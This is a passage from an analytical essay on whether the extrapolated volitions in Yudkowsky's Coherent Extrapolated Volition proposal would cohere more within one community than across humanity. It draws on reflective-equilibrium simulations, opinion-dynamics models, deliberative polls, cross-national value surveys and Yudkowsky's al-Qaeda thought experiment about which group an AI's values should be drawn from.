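| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
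| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |

The starting figures differ because each row includes only people who reached a full equilibrium with that row's weights. Freivogel attributes the gain in agreement to systematicity, which limits people to theories that derive many claims from few principles. The table fits that explanation, but faithfulness also seems to matter. Systematicity has the same weight in the third and fourth rows, but similarity rises by 0.06 when people hold loosely to their initial commitments and by only 0.01 when they hold to them more firmly.

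Yudkowsky's formula for CEV doesn't require people to want a tidier set of things. If Hills is right that rational people needn't systematise their desires, an AI would have no justification for doing it for them, and it might find less convergence if it didn't. The weights on tidiness and faithfulness could also differ between traditions. A congregation that reveres its founding texts might give faithfulness far more weight than a philosophy department would. Freivogel always gave both members of a pair the same weights, so the simulations don't show how far apart a member of that congregation and a philosopher would end up.

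A second set of simulations began from every possible set of commitments on each of 30 topics, 2,186 per topic. On a typical topic, about 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria. Yet on every topic, people still disagreed about each of the seven sentences after reflection, with some accepting it and others accepting its negation.

### Ten people reflecting alone

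In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model and found even less agreement. In their simulations, ten people each decide which cases fall under a rule. A case is a combination of five yes-or-no features. If the cases were promises, for example, the features might include whether someone made the promise freely and whether keeping it would hurt anyone. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, such as "you may break this promise, and any promise that differs from it in at most one feature".

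People consider the cases one at a time and have intuitions about which side of the rule some of them belong on. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, a person can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Nobody reverses an earlier verdict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose these procedures to make reflection easy, and each person is certain to end up with a rule that fits all their own verdicts.

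When the ten started with different rules, they ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped a lot. Averaged over the other conditions, the worst result for groups that shared a starting rule was better than the best result for groups that didn't. But even people with the same starting rule often reached different equilibria. The number of equilibria stayed reliably low only when they also handled conflicts in similar ways, ranked the features' importance the same way, had the same number of intuitions and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination very unlikely among real people.

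Intuitions made agreement harder. Each conflict between an intuition and a rule gives people another choice, and two people who choose differently will bring different rules to the next case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving the intuitions a common pattern, so that people felt inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain key feature. This made agreement easier when there were few intuitions but made no noticeable difference when there were many.

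These results favour the view that neither a community nor humanity would cohere. They also show that a shared starting point can matter, but the simulations only compare people who start with identical rules to people who start with different ones. Members of a real community are somewhere in between, and the survey evidence suggests that most are much nearer to the second group. The results don't show whether starting slightly closer together would help slightly or hardly at all.

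A tradition might supply more than a starting rule. Two judges trained in English law have read many of the same cases and learned to treat the same features as important. If MacIntyre is right that traditions shape how people reason, their members would share several of the conditions that kept the number of equilibria low. But most communities contain people trained in more than one tradition, and sharing only some of those conditions did not guarantee a low number of equilibria.

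### Why the two models disagree

Part of the difference is in what they measure. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count exact matches, and exact matches were uncommon in Freivogel's simulations too. People with different rules can still give many of the same verdicts. With five features there are 32 possible cases. Suppose one person's central case has all five features and another's has none, and each accepts any case that differs from the central one in at most one feature. Their rules are as far apart as two such rules can be, but each accepts only six cases, so both reject 20 of the 32. Baumgaertner and Lassiter checked whether the final rules nearly matched, and mostly they didn't, but they compared the rules rather than how often people gave the same verdict.

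The rest of the difference comes from how people reflect. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, people see all the sentences at once, can take back anything they have accepted and prefer simple, far-reaching theories. In the other model, they meet one case at a time, can't undo a verdict and have no reason to prefer one rule over another if both fit. Their early choices therefore have lasting effects, and nothing draws them towards a small number of attractive rules.

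The first kind of reflection seems closer to CEV. Arbital describes people who could think as fast as the AI and "consider all the arguments", and such people would presumably revisit their early verdicts. But they could reconsider everything and still not know which of two conflicting convictions to give up. Even in Freivogel's simulations, 23% of the people who reached a full equilibrium could have reached a different one from the same starting point, because some choices were tied.

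An AI would treat some of this divergence as uncertainty. In Arbital's account, it would act only on what most people would *predictably* want. If a person's view of promises depended on which case came first, the AI would find spread in that person's volition, and that person might not count strongly for or against a wish. Ten people who ended with ten different rules might then give the AI little to act on, but also little firm opposition to the things they agreed about.

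Yudkowsky expects much of the agreement to come from learning new facts. Neither model includes this, because the simulated people know all the logical links or all the features of a case from the start. Both models therefore test the effect of greater consistency and leave out disagreements that better information would resolve.

### Agreement between rival doctrines

Rawls hoped that people with different religions and moral philosophies could all accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Everyone would be in reflective equilibrium, and their different equilibria would overlap on justice. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, used a version of the same formal model to study when this is likely. The simulated citizens revise their views one sentence at a time, which is closer to what real people can manage. They start with random judgments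 about everyday morality and may come to accept any of four moral doctrines and one political conception of justice.

Over 70,000 runs, citizens accepted the political conception 34.7% of the time on average. They accepted it in 74.5% of runs when all four doctrines implied it, in 32.7% when two implied it and the other two were neutral, and in none when all four were neutral.

The last result follows almost directly from the design. Citizens started with no political judgments, so only a doctrine could give them a reason to accept the conception. Lohse proposes adding such judgments and expects people in the same political culture to start with similar ones, which would presumably raise the rate of agreement. That would favour a community, but Lohse didn't simulate it.

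The results suggest that a rule shared by all humanity needs support from inside each tradition. Catholics, Hindus and secular liberals could keep disagreeing about God and still agree that nobody should torture prisoners, if each doctrine condemns torture. A rule that their doctrines don't bear on would need other support, such as a shared experience of living under it, which members of a community are more likely to have.

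### Everyday conduct and ideal worlds

In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Armstrong argues that coherence gets harder with more extrapolation because ideology affects people's daily conduct much less than their plans for the universe. Reality and dealings with other people temper everyday conduct, he says, while someone can hold an idea of a perfect world for years and hardly test it against either. He thinks the paradise of a Marxist, a libertarian or a fundamentalist would almost always be hell for the other two, and quite possibly for the person who imagined it.

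Armstrong expects the clause "were more the people we wished we were" to give such ideals great influence. But his argument doesn't distinguish the size of a decision from the amount of reflection. An AI could extrapolate a man through a thousand years of reflection on whether to forgive his brother, or through five minutes on how to redesign the galaxy. Armstrong describes disagreement that grows with the size of the decision. It would also grow with reflection if reflection led people to care more about their grand ideals, but some people might instead decide that those ideals had been foolish.

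His argument also gives little support to the idea that extrapolated volitions cohere better within a community. Marxists and libertarians are often neighbours, so their ideals divide communities as well as humanity at large. A community's volitions would cohere better only if its members shared an ideal, as the members of a monastery might.

The main reply in the comments is evidently from Yudkowsky, since its writer describes what he had and hadn't worked out when he proposed CEV. He says the AI would model someone who expected the same things to happen as the AI did, not a fundamentalist screaming that the AI was wrong after being told that God doesn't exist. Grand ideals would then matter only as they applied to "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios".

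This is close to Lewis's imaginative acquaintance, and it would probably remove some disagreements. A Marxist who has only pictured a classless society in outline might feel differently about it after living through an ordinary week there in the model, with its committee meetings and arguments over housing. A libertarian might react the same way to a world of private roads and courts. Both could end up wanting lives closer to those they already know how to live.

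A nun and a nightclub owner could each picture the other's life in full and still prefer their own. Familiarity might also affect which imagined lives people like, which would help volitions cohere within a community whose members are used to the same way of life. People's reactions to a concrete life may conflict with convictions they still hold after living it. Yudkowsky says he is unsure how the AI should balance what people decide in words against their urges.

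Everyday agreement may be shallower than Armstrong assumes. One commenter attributes it mainly to "social reality", and another replies that social reality makes people behave alike long before it makes them value the same things. A libertarian and a Marxist may be polite for different reasons, and a detailed model of their lives would reveal those reasons as well as the politeness.

Armstrong would prefer to reverse the order, finding humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolating it afterwards. Reflection could then no longer drive people apart, because the AI would be extrapolating a single combined volition. Whether a community cohered better than humanity would depend entirely on how much its members agree today. But wishes that conflict only because of a mistake would cancel out before anyone corrected it. For example, the dam that divided two villages would drop out of their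 combined volition before extrapolation, and learning during extrapolation that it wouldn't flood any fields might not bring it back.

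## Whether living and talking together produces agreement

In the simulations of reflection, people didn't talk to each other. Yudkowsky's formula has people growing up together, and a Finn and a Tamil who worked side by side for fifty years would probably change each other's minds about something. Neighbours already influence each other this way, which is one reason to expect a community's volitions to cohere. But the same influence could make humanity's volitions cohere, unless people influence only members of their own community.

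### Moving towards the average

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot set out the general form of a simple model of social influence in which each person's view is a number. In every round, people replace their view with a weighted average of the views around them, usually including their own, without learning any facts or weighing any arguments.

Suppose two equally large communities disagree about how much of their income people should give to relatives in need. The average view is 10% in one and 30% in the other. In each round, everybody gives weight $e$ to the other community's average and the remaining $1-e$ to their own community's. If the two averages are $x$ and $y$, the new averages are

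$$x' = (1-e)x + ey \qquad\qquad y' = (1-e)y + ex$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$x' - y' = (1-2e)(x-y)$$

Everyone in a community calculates the same figure, so each community is unanimous after one round. The gap between the communities closes more slowly.

| Weight on the other community ($e$) | Rounds for the gap to halve | Gap after 50 rounds (20 points at the start) |
|---|---|---|
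| 0 | never | 20 points |
| 0.001 | 346 | 18.1 points |
| 0.01 | 34 | 7.3 points |
| 0.1 | 3 | almost nothing |

In this model, communities cohere first and humanity coheres later as long as contact never ceases, so a community's advantage is temporary. How much of that advantage remains depends on when the AI stops extrapolating and on how long a round takes, which the model doesn't specify. At $e = 0.001$, fifty imagined years leave nine-tenths of the gap if a round is a year, but less than 1% if a round is a week.

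The two sides needn't influence each other equally. Suppose Icelanders give everyone else a weight of 0.1, while everyone else gives Icelanders a weight of 0.0001. If Icelanders start at 10% and the rest of the world at 30%, they all end up at 29.98%, so humanity coheres only because Icelanders have given up their view.

### Keeping to one's own kind

People tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, the economists Golub and Jackson (2011) calculated how much this slows averaging. They assume people form links at random but are more likely to form them within their own group. Their measure of homophily, $h$, is 0 if people ignore group membership and 1 if they have no links outside their group. With two equal groups, $h$ is the share of a person's links inside the group minus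 the share outside, or $1-2e$. Each round multiplies the gap by this same number.

For a large and reasonably well-connected population of $n$ people, the number of rounds needed to get close to consensus is roughly

$$\frac{\log n}{\log(1/h)}$$

and the true figure is within a factor of two of this. Here are the results for two equal groups.

| Links outside one's own group | Population of 400,000 | Population of 8 billion |
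|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 rounds | 102 rounds |
| 1% | 638 rounds | 1,129 rounds |

A population 20,000 times larger takes less than twice as long to reach consensus, but cutting outside links to a tenth multiplies the time by eleven. The size of humanity is therefore a fairly small obstacle. A well-mixed world would reach consensus sooner than a country the size of Iceland whose two halves hardly spoke to each other.

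Making more friends doesn't help people agree across groups unless the mix of insiders and outsiders among their friends changes. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of someone with nine friends inside her group and one outside. Her outside friend supplies 10% of the influence on her, and her own group pulls her back toward its view. If she doubles her friends to eighteen inside and two outside, the outside influence is still 10%. Golub and Jackson point out that software for finding like-minded people could spread news faster, because everyone has more links, but slow consensus. An AI that imagined everyone with more friends would have the same problem if people mostly chose them from their own group.

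A community may also contain the groups that slow consensus down. Golub and Jackson cite an October 2004 poll in which 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. By March 2006, the figures were 41% and 7%. The gap had shrunk by only four points, even though the question was factual and the two groups shared a country and mostly a language.

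It is less clear whether people average their values as they average their guesses about facts. Golub and Jackson mention a laboratory experiment in which repeated averaging described people's behaviour better than more sophisticated rules did, but its participants were trying to learn something that had a right answer. Other people's guesses about the weight of an ox are evidence of its weight, but if you think eating beef is wrong, you may not see your neighbours' eating it as evidence of anything. Velleman would say that you'd still feel some pressure to make sense to them. That fits another interpretation of the model, in which people are worse off when they behave differently from those they deal with, as they might be if they spoke a different dialect.

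People may also hold on to part of what they started with. Golub and Jackson consider a version in which everyone always gives some weight to their original view, and in that version nobody reaches a full consensus. Suppose this weight is 0.1, and people divide the rest between the two communities as before. Two members of the same community end up a tenth as far apart as they began. The gap between the communities settles at

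$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 2e \times 0.9}$$

of its original size, which is 36% if $e$ is 0.1 and 85% if $e$ is 0.01.

This version gives the community a permanent advantage. If differences between the communities' averages account for 12% of the variance at the start, their share at the end is about 64% when $e$ is 0.1 and 91% when $e$ is 0.01. The total variance across humanity still falls by at least nine-tenths in both cases, but most of the remaining disagreement is between the communities.

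### When people stop listening

In DeGroot's model, people listen to views no matter how far they are from their own. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published a variant in 2002, known as bounded confidence, in which people average only the views within a certain distance of their own. In their simulations, people reached consensus when that distance was large and stayed in separate camps when it was small.

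For example, three people in one community might start at 1, 2 and 3 on some scale, and three in another at 5, 6 and 7.

| Round | Tolerance of 2 | Tolerance of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2.75 and 5.25, 6, 6 | 2, 2.75, 3.4 and 4.6, 5.25, 6 |
| 2 | all at 2.25 and all at 5.75 | 3.19, 3.6, 4 and 4, 4.4, 4.81 |
| 3 | no further change | all six at 4 |

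With a tolerance of 2, the moderates at 3 and 5 listen to each other in the first round, but each also listens to two neighbours with less moderate views, who pull them back. The moderates are then 2.5 apart, too far to listen to each other again, and the communities settle 3.5 apart. With slightly more tolerance, all six people agree after three rounds.

An AI that modelled people this way would need to know how tolerant they'd be after extrapolation. More knowledge might make them more tolerant if they ignore distant views mainly because they have never heard them explained well. It would do less for someone who already understands the case for arranged marriage and gives it no weight. Tolerance also need not be the same on every subject, and the camps need not match existing communities, so a town where people's views range from 1 to 7 could itself split into camps.

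In Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of how culture spreads, neighbouring villages on a grid are more likely to interact if their cultures are similar. A culture is a list of features, such as religion, dress and cooking, and each feature can take one of several forms, or traits. At every step, a village meets a random neighbour, and the chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they match. If they interact, the village copies one of its neighbour's traits that it doesn't have.

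Similar villages therefore become more similar, while villages with nothing in common never interact. The process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Axelrod found that it often left several uniform regions that shared nothing with the regions next to them, although the model gives villages no preference for being different.

The number of regions rose with the number of possible traits for each feature but fell with the number of features. More features give villages more to disagree about, but also more chances to have something in common. With ten possible traits for each feature, the chance that two random villages start with nothing in common is about 59% with five features and 35% with ten.

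In Axelrod's model, neighbours converge and distant regions stay different, so communities agree more than the whole population does. The borders between regions last only because neighbouring regions can have nothing at all in common. If every village shared even one feature, no village would ever lose it, because villages copy only traits they lack. Every pair of neighbours would then always have some chance of interacting, and the process could stop only when the whole grid was the same. If people everywhere share the basic emotions, as Yudkowsky argues, or if the AI gave everyone a common language, permanent borders could not arise by Axelrod's rules.

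Two families might share a language, a street and a love of football and still never discuss religion. In Axelrod's model, having anything in common eventually lets people influence each other on everything else, but in Hegselmann and Krause's, people who are too far apart on a subject stay apart on it. Which model is closer to the truth depends partly on whether contact makes people more willing to listen.

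### A day of talk in Omagh

Researchers brought Catholic and Protestant parents together in Omagh, Northern Ireland, on 27 January 2007 to discuss the future of local schools. They were holding a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland* describes it as the first deliberative poll in a deeply divided society. The researchers interviewed 568 parents, 124 of whom attended the event, and surveyed a control group of 150 (*How Can You Think That?*, 2013).

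The slides in ARK's *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018) show how each community judged the other before and after.

| Judgement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics who thought Protestants were open to reason | 33% | 56% |
| Catholics who thought Protestants were trustworthy | 49% | 58% |
| Protestants who thought Catholics were open to reason | 37% | 46% |
| Protestants who thought Catholics were trustworthy | 47% | 62% |

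These are large changes for one day. They also suggest that the bounded-confidence model is too pessimistic in assuming a fixed tolerance. If you decide that someone is open to reason, you'll presumably give their views more weight, so contact could increase the willingness to listen that further contact depends on. However, the parents who came had agreed to spend a day with the other community, and those who stayed at home may have been warier.

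The parents changed their minds about schools too. Support for partnerships with the closest schools, whatever their denomination, rose from 60% to 72%, and support for keeping all the existing types of school fell from 60% to 43%. But they did not agree more overall. Across the 17 policy options for which ARK gives figures, support was on average about 14 percentage points from an even split before the day and about 13 points after it.

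The poll also could not have shown the two communities converging much on school policy, because they hardly differed to begin with. *How Can You Think That?* notes that Catholics opposed to mixed classes could expect to hear about as many arguments for mixing from other Catholics as from Protestants. The Omagh poll is therefore better evidence about trust between the communities than about their values.

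A later event addressed a question that does divide them. In *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?*, Pow and Garry compared it with a discussion of a less divisive one, also in Northern Ireland. In autumn 2018, 75 people spent two weekends discussing social care for the elderly, and 63% said afterwards that their views had changed. In March 2019, 49 people spent a day discussing whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland, and 55% said their views had not changed. More than 90% of each group found the discussion respectful.

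We would expect this result if people hold more tightly to the views that define their community. However, the group that changed less also had much less time, and people who say they have changed their minds may have moved in any direction. The result does suggest that people can respect each other without persuading each other, so a unionist and a nationalist might still want different flags after fifty imagined years of treating each other with respect.

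### Across 27 countries

Europolis, held just before the 2009 European elections, used the same method with 348 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union, who met to discuss climate change and immigration. *Europolis and the European Wide Public Sphere*, by Fishkin, Luskin and Siu, reports that 84% thought the other participants had respected what they said even when disagreeing with it.

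| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The EU should cut greenhouse gases as much as possible | 72% | 85% |
| Fighting climate change matters more than economic growth | 49% | 61% |
| Immigrants must be committed to the country's way of life | 69% | 52% |
| Illegal immigrants should go back to their own country | 23% | 22% |
| "I am just from my own country" | 72% | 56% |

After talking, people agreed more about cutting emissions but less about whether immigrants must adopt the local way of life, where a clear majority became an almost even split. Opinion about sending illegal immigrants home did not change.

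These figures pool everyone, so they don't show whether countries moved closer together. If support for cutting emissions had risen by 13 points in every country, the gap between Poland and Sweden would have stayed the same. The fall in the number of participants who felt they belonged only to their own country may be more relevant. List and Koenig-Archibugi suggested that a people can form by acting together, and after a few days some of these participants had begun to feel part of a larger people. That feeling could make people take foreigners' wishes more seriously without making their own wishes more similar.

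### Whether talk narrows disagreement

The most direct test is *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022), which pools 21 deliberative polls, including Europolis. In these polls, small groups discussed subjects from crime to the British monarchy. The study compares the spread of opinions within each group on each issue before and after discussion, a total of 2,601 comparisons. Spread is measured by the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1.

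The spread fell in 59.5% of the comparisons, and the average fall across all of them was only 0.013. To show how small this is, Luskin and colleagues imagine twenty people whose positions on the scale have a standard deviation of 0.245. If one person near the bottom moves up by 0.1 and one at the top moves down by 0.1, the spread falls by 0.015, slightly more than the real average.

A small effect could still add up. A drop of 0.013 from 0.245 is about 5%, and if each further weekend cut the spread by another 5%, it would halve in about thirteen weekends. But if people changed their minds because they heard arguments that were new to them, later weekends might have no effect. Luskin and colleagues say that a few days of discussion can hardly undo a lifetime of circumstances and experiences. The polls are therefore limited evidence about an imagined upbringing, which would give people another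 lifetime of both.

Luskin and colleagues also explain why better discussion needn't produce agreement. They define a person's "full-consideration" attitude as the one they would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by a volition. Weighing arguments should bring a group's opinions closer to these attitudes, which may be more or less spread out than the opinions people start with. Mixing mostly with similar people and following one-sided news tend to push people towards extremes, while ignorance and inattention keep them near the middle. Someone who has never thought about pensions may give a neutral answer, then learn more and find that she cares a great deal. They take the slight narrowing to suggest that the forces pushing people apart are a little stronger than those keeping them in the middle. Nobody has measured the full-consideration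 attitudes themselves.

In ordinary conversation, people look for approval and avoid arguments, which Luskin and colleagues expect to make groups more uniform. Deliberative polls try to limit this pressure with neutral moderators, balanced briefings and private questionnaires. Decades of village life might therefore make people much more alike than a hundred weekends of deliberative polling would.

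That would help a community only if its members wanted the AI to count this sort of influence, because in the 2004 proposal social forces matter only if we want them to. Suppose a man learns that he came to oppose a new mosque mainly because his friends went quiet whenever he defended it. He may well want the AI to disregard that influence, but he might feel differently about having learned patience from the same friends. If many people would want the AI to ignore the pressure to conform, it would have to leave out one of the most reliable causes of similarity between neighbours. The community would then lose more agreement than humanity would, since people feel that pressure mostly from those they live among.

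### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Talk can also organise a disagreement without reducing it. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, use energy as an example. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. People who learn this can place them on a line from cheap to clean. Someone who most wants wind will then rank gas second and coal last, and someone who most wants coal will rank wind last.

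A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. To measure how close a group comes to this, List and colleagues find the line that fits the most people and calculate what share of the group it fits. With three options and no ties, the share can't be lower than two-thirds, because each line fits four of the six possible rankings.

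They compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls and found that this share increased. The increase was larger on less familiar issues and among participants who seemed to have learned the most. Agreement about what to do did not generally increase.

So people came closer to agreeing on what the choice was about while still choosing differently. This makes majority votes less likely to cycle, with each option losing to another, because nobody whose ranking fits the line puts gas last. It also identifies a compromise that a majority prefers to each alternative. That may be enough for a government, but an AI that needs strong agreement would still find some people who want wind turbines and others who want cheap coal.

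A community may already have a line of this kind, such as left and right in politics or strict and liberal in religion. List and colleagues expect preferences to fall along a line more easily when a natural one exists. But they also describe how people can construct a line by discussing the reasons for and against each option, and the polls suggest that strangers can make some progress towards this in a weekend. Here too, the community's advantage seems to be a head start.

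### Forty years of trade and television

Countries' values have mostly moved apart since 1981, despite decades of contact between them. Jackson and Medvedev analyzed answers to 40 survey questions about values from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The differences between countries' average answers grew on 27 of the 40 questions.

Differences between countries grew most on questions about tolerance and individual freedom. The standard deviation of countries' averages rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between the first surveys and the latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

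Disagreement within countries showed no general trend. The typical country became more united relative to humanity because humanity became more divided. Suppose 12% of the variance in some value initially lay between countries. If variation within countries stayed the same, a 42% rise in the standard deviation between them would raise that share to about 22%.

At the same time, countries near each other became more alike, and the link between geographic proximity and similar values more than doubled in strength. Countries with similar religions also had similar values. This looks much like Axelrod's grid, with regions growing more uniform internally and more distinct from one another. However, the divergence may be ending. It was fastest in the earlier surveys, and in the 33 countries with data for all three decades, differences were no greater in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

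Values can also change everywhere without converging. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a 2025 study of 25,422 people in 90 societies, found that unwritten rules about everyday behaviour have generally relaxed. If every society relaxed its rules by the same amount, the differences between societies would stay the same.

Contact may still draw communities together even when they have grown further apart. Suppose that in the averaging model, changing circumstances also push two communities apart by one point every round. The gap then settles where the push and the pull are equal, at $1/(2e)$ points. That is 50 points if $e$ is 0.01, and 5 points if $e$ is 0.1. Two communities that started 20 points apart would diverge in the first case and converge in the second, though they influence each other in both. Between 1981 and 2022 the push was evidently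 stronger than the pull, but most Australians and Pakistanis had never talked to each other. Buying someone's cotton or watching their films is a weak form of contact compared with sharing a classroom or a family.

An imagined upbringing could make the pull much stronger. Whether it would also weaken the push depends on where the push comes from. If countries' values diverged because some got rich before others, giving everyone the same comfortable life should weaken it. The evidence for this is mixed. Rich countries tend to have similar values, but Hong Kong and Canada had about the same income per person in 2000, and both roughly doubled it by 2020. People in both places became more accepting of homosexuality over that period, yet the gap in acceptance between them grew by half.

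## What a community's agreement would be worth

Judging from the surveys, a typical community's volitions would probably cohere slightly better than humanity's. The builders of an AI might therefore want to extrapolate one community's volitions and leave everyone else out. Whether they would have a good reason to depends on why the community's members agree, and on how much an AI would lose by including people who disagree with them.

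### Shared errors and missing dissenters

We usually take agreement among many people as evidence that they are right. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 1,001 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real groups rarely do so well. People who rely on the same evidence, language and concepts tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never discuss the question.

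Suppose a community's upbringing gives its members a 70% chance of being right on four questions out of five, but only a 20% chance on the fifth. Each member is right 60% of the time overall. Here is how often the majority would be right.

| Who judges | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1,001 people with unrelated mistakes | almost always |
| One large community | 80% |
| Ten large communities with unrelated upbringings | about 92% |
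| 100 such communities | almost always |

Adding more members of the same community doesn't help but adding other communities does, as in the search for a faint common wish. Real communities share some errors, though.

The calculation applies only to judgments that can be correct, such as whether a vaccine is dangerous. Such beliefs influence what people want. A perfect extrapolation would correct the false ones, so it would no longer matter who had shared them. An AI that extrapolated clumsily, or only a little, would leave many false beliefs in place. A community's head start is also largest under such limited extrapolation, so its agreement may look strongest when it is least reliable.

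Arbital imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and telling it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Consulting more Greeks would have done little to correct that goal. In *Position*, a paper on whether AI should follow people's preferences, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. In some places, for example, people regard bribes as an ordinary way to get things done, and an AI that adopted local norms would help them pay. But this argument is about what people want now. On reflection, people who pay bribes might agree just as widely that they would rather get their permits without paying.

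Agreement can also come from the absence of people who would have disagreed. An AI that can model minds would find dissenters who keep quiet, but not those who have been expelled or killed. Spain expelled its practising Jews in 1492 and, from 1609, the descendants of its Muslims. Spaniards presumably agreed more about religion afterwards, and further reflection by those who remained would not restore the wishes of the people expelled. Extrapolating from all of humanity would at least include the exiles' descendants in places like Istanbul and Tunis, though it could not include people who had been killed for their dissent.

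Other dissenters adapt. A girl whose village laughs at women who study may stop wanting to study, and by forty she may sincerely have no interest in it. She might want it again if she learned how much women elsewhere enjoy it. She would probably be less likely to regain that desire if the AI extrapolated her volition only among the people who had laughed.

The economist Amartya Sen has a proposal that might help her. Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen’s account*, describe his distinction between "closed" impartiality, which relies on a group's own members, and "open" impartiality, which also includes outside observers in the reasoning. Sen criticizes John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. According to an article on openDemocracy, he accepts that the veil removes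 vested interests but objects that it doesn't ensure open scrutiny of the values of those behind it.

Outsiders can question a community's values without having their own wishes counted. So Sen's argument is a reason to let Icelanders grow up with the rest of humanity, even if the AI then counts only Icelanders' wishes. Critics have asked why anyone would change their beliefs just because outsiders object. Bréban and Gilardone find an answer in Adam Smith's account of sympathy, through which other people's views of us gradually change how we judge ourselves.

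### Advice an enemy could accept

Yudkowsky had a different reason for including everyone. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His first answer was that, like any careless programmers, they would probably kill everyone, in their case by filling the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an.

He then imagines a much more capable team that has solved the technical problems and is cautious enough to check its own work. Its members still have al-Qaeda's morals, and would destroy Israel and the United States and subordinate women to men. By their own standards they are nice people, and they dread building something that would horrify future Muslim scholars.

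One of the terrorists on the team suggests that they imagine an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence, work out what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam, and then follow that advice themselves, since they are sinners too. A colleague proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says, but an atheist would never agree to that, and he might misread it. The advice has to be general enough to rescue people from errors they don't know they are making. The atheist also has to be able to accept it, because he would want the terrorists to follow it themselves.

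Yudkowsky, taking the atheist's part, asks what he would tell terrorists who honestly wanted to avoid a disaster, and resolves to do that himself. He expects the terrorists to tell him to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and had grown up with humanity, rather than trust the person he is now. They would still worry that this version carried his mistakes, so they would also tell him to include the whole world in the extrapolation. They would prefer him to include only Islam, but know that he would refuse.

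In the same discussion, Yudkowsky mentions Dennis, an imaginary man who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky will listen to general advice from anyone, but he deletes the adviser's name from it first. An Icelander's advice to "extrapolate Iceland" would become "extrapolate your own community", which al-Qaeda could follow by extrapolating al-Qaeda.

The rule "Extrapolate whichever community coheres best" contains no names, so deleting names leaves it unchanged. But an organisation that recruits believers and expels doubters would probably cohere better than Iceland, so few Icelanders would want anyone to follow the rule.

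Arbital compares the agreement Yudkowsky hopes for to one between two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program an answer into an AI, but both could accept an AI that worked out the mass from evidence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the scientists are asking about the same quantity, and Arbital concedes that people may not all be asking the same moral question.

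One critic, who proposes extrapolating Nobel laureates, is unconvinced by this argument. The critic would rather have al-Qaeda's programmers extrapolate all of humanity than choose a group themselves, but sees no reason to accept the same restriction, because anyone can judge that al-Qaeda's group would be worse than humanity and that the laureates would be better. The critic also accuses Yudkowsky of inconsistency, because he had rejected a similar argument for modesty about disagreements over facts.

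This objection is partly right. Terrorists can be confident and wrong without everyone who is confident being wrong, and sometimes we have good evidence that one group has better judgment than another. But the thought experiment is about errors that the programmers can't see. The terrorists would also be happy to rely on their own judgment, and, as a commenter on the proposal points out, a programmer really is ignorant of some features of his own morality.

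If extrapolation works well, it should give everyone else most of the laureates' wisdom, so we would lose little by including everyone. We would lose much more if most people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, a possibility that Yudkowsky takes seriously. But if the programmers have misjudged the laureates, excluding everyone else could be a permanent mistake.

In any case, the objection supports choosing a group because it is good, but the case for choosing a typical community is that its members agree. Their agreement is no evidence that they are wiser than anyone else.

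### Choosing a base because it agrees

Yudkowsky would let an AI look for a version of CEV that coheres, but only within limits:

- It looks for coherence and for nothing else.
- It tries only a few options.
- It stops at an answer that is good enough.
- No option manufactures agreement that isn't there.
- An outsider to the process, whom he calls the Last Judge, looks at the answer and checks that it makes sense.

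Every option must also be a plausible way of asking what humanity wants, which rules out a single community. "What do Icelanders want?" is a good question, but it is a different one, and Yudkowsky warns against getting a coherent answer by switching questions.

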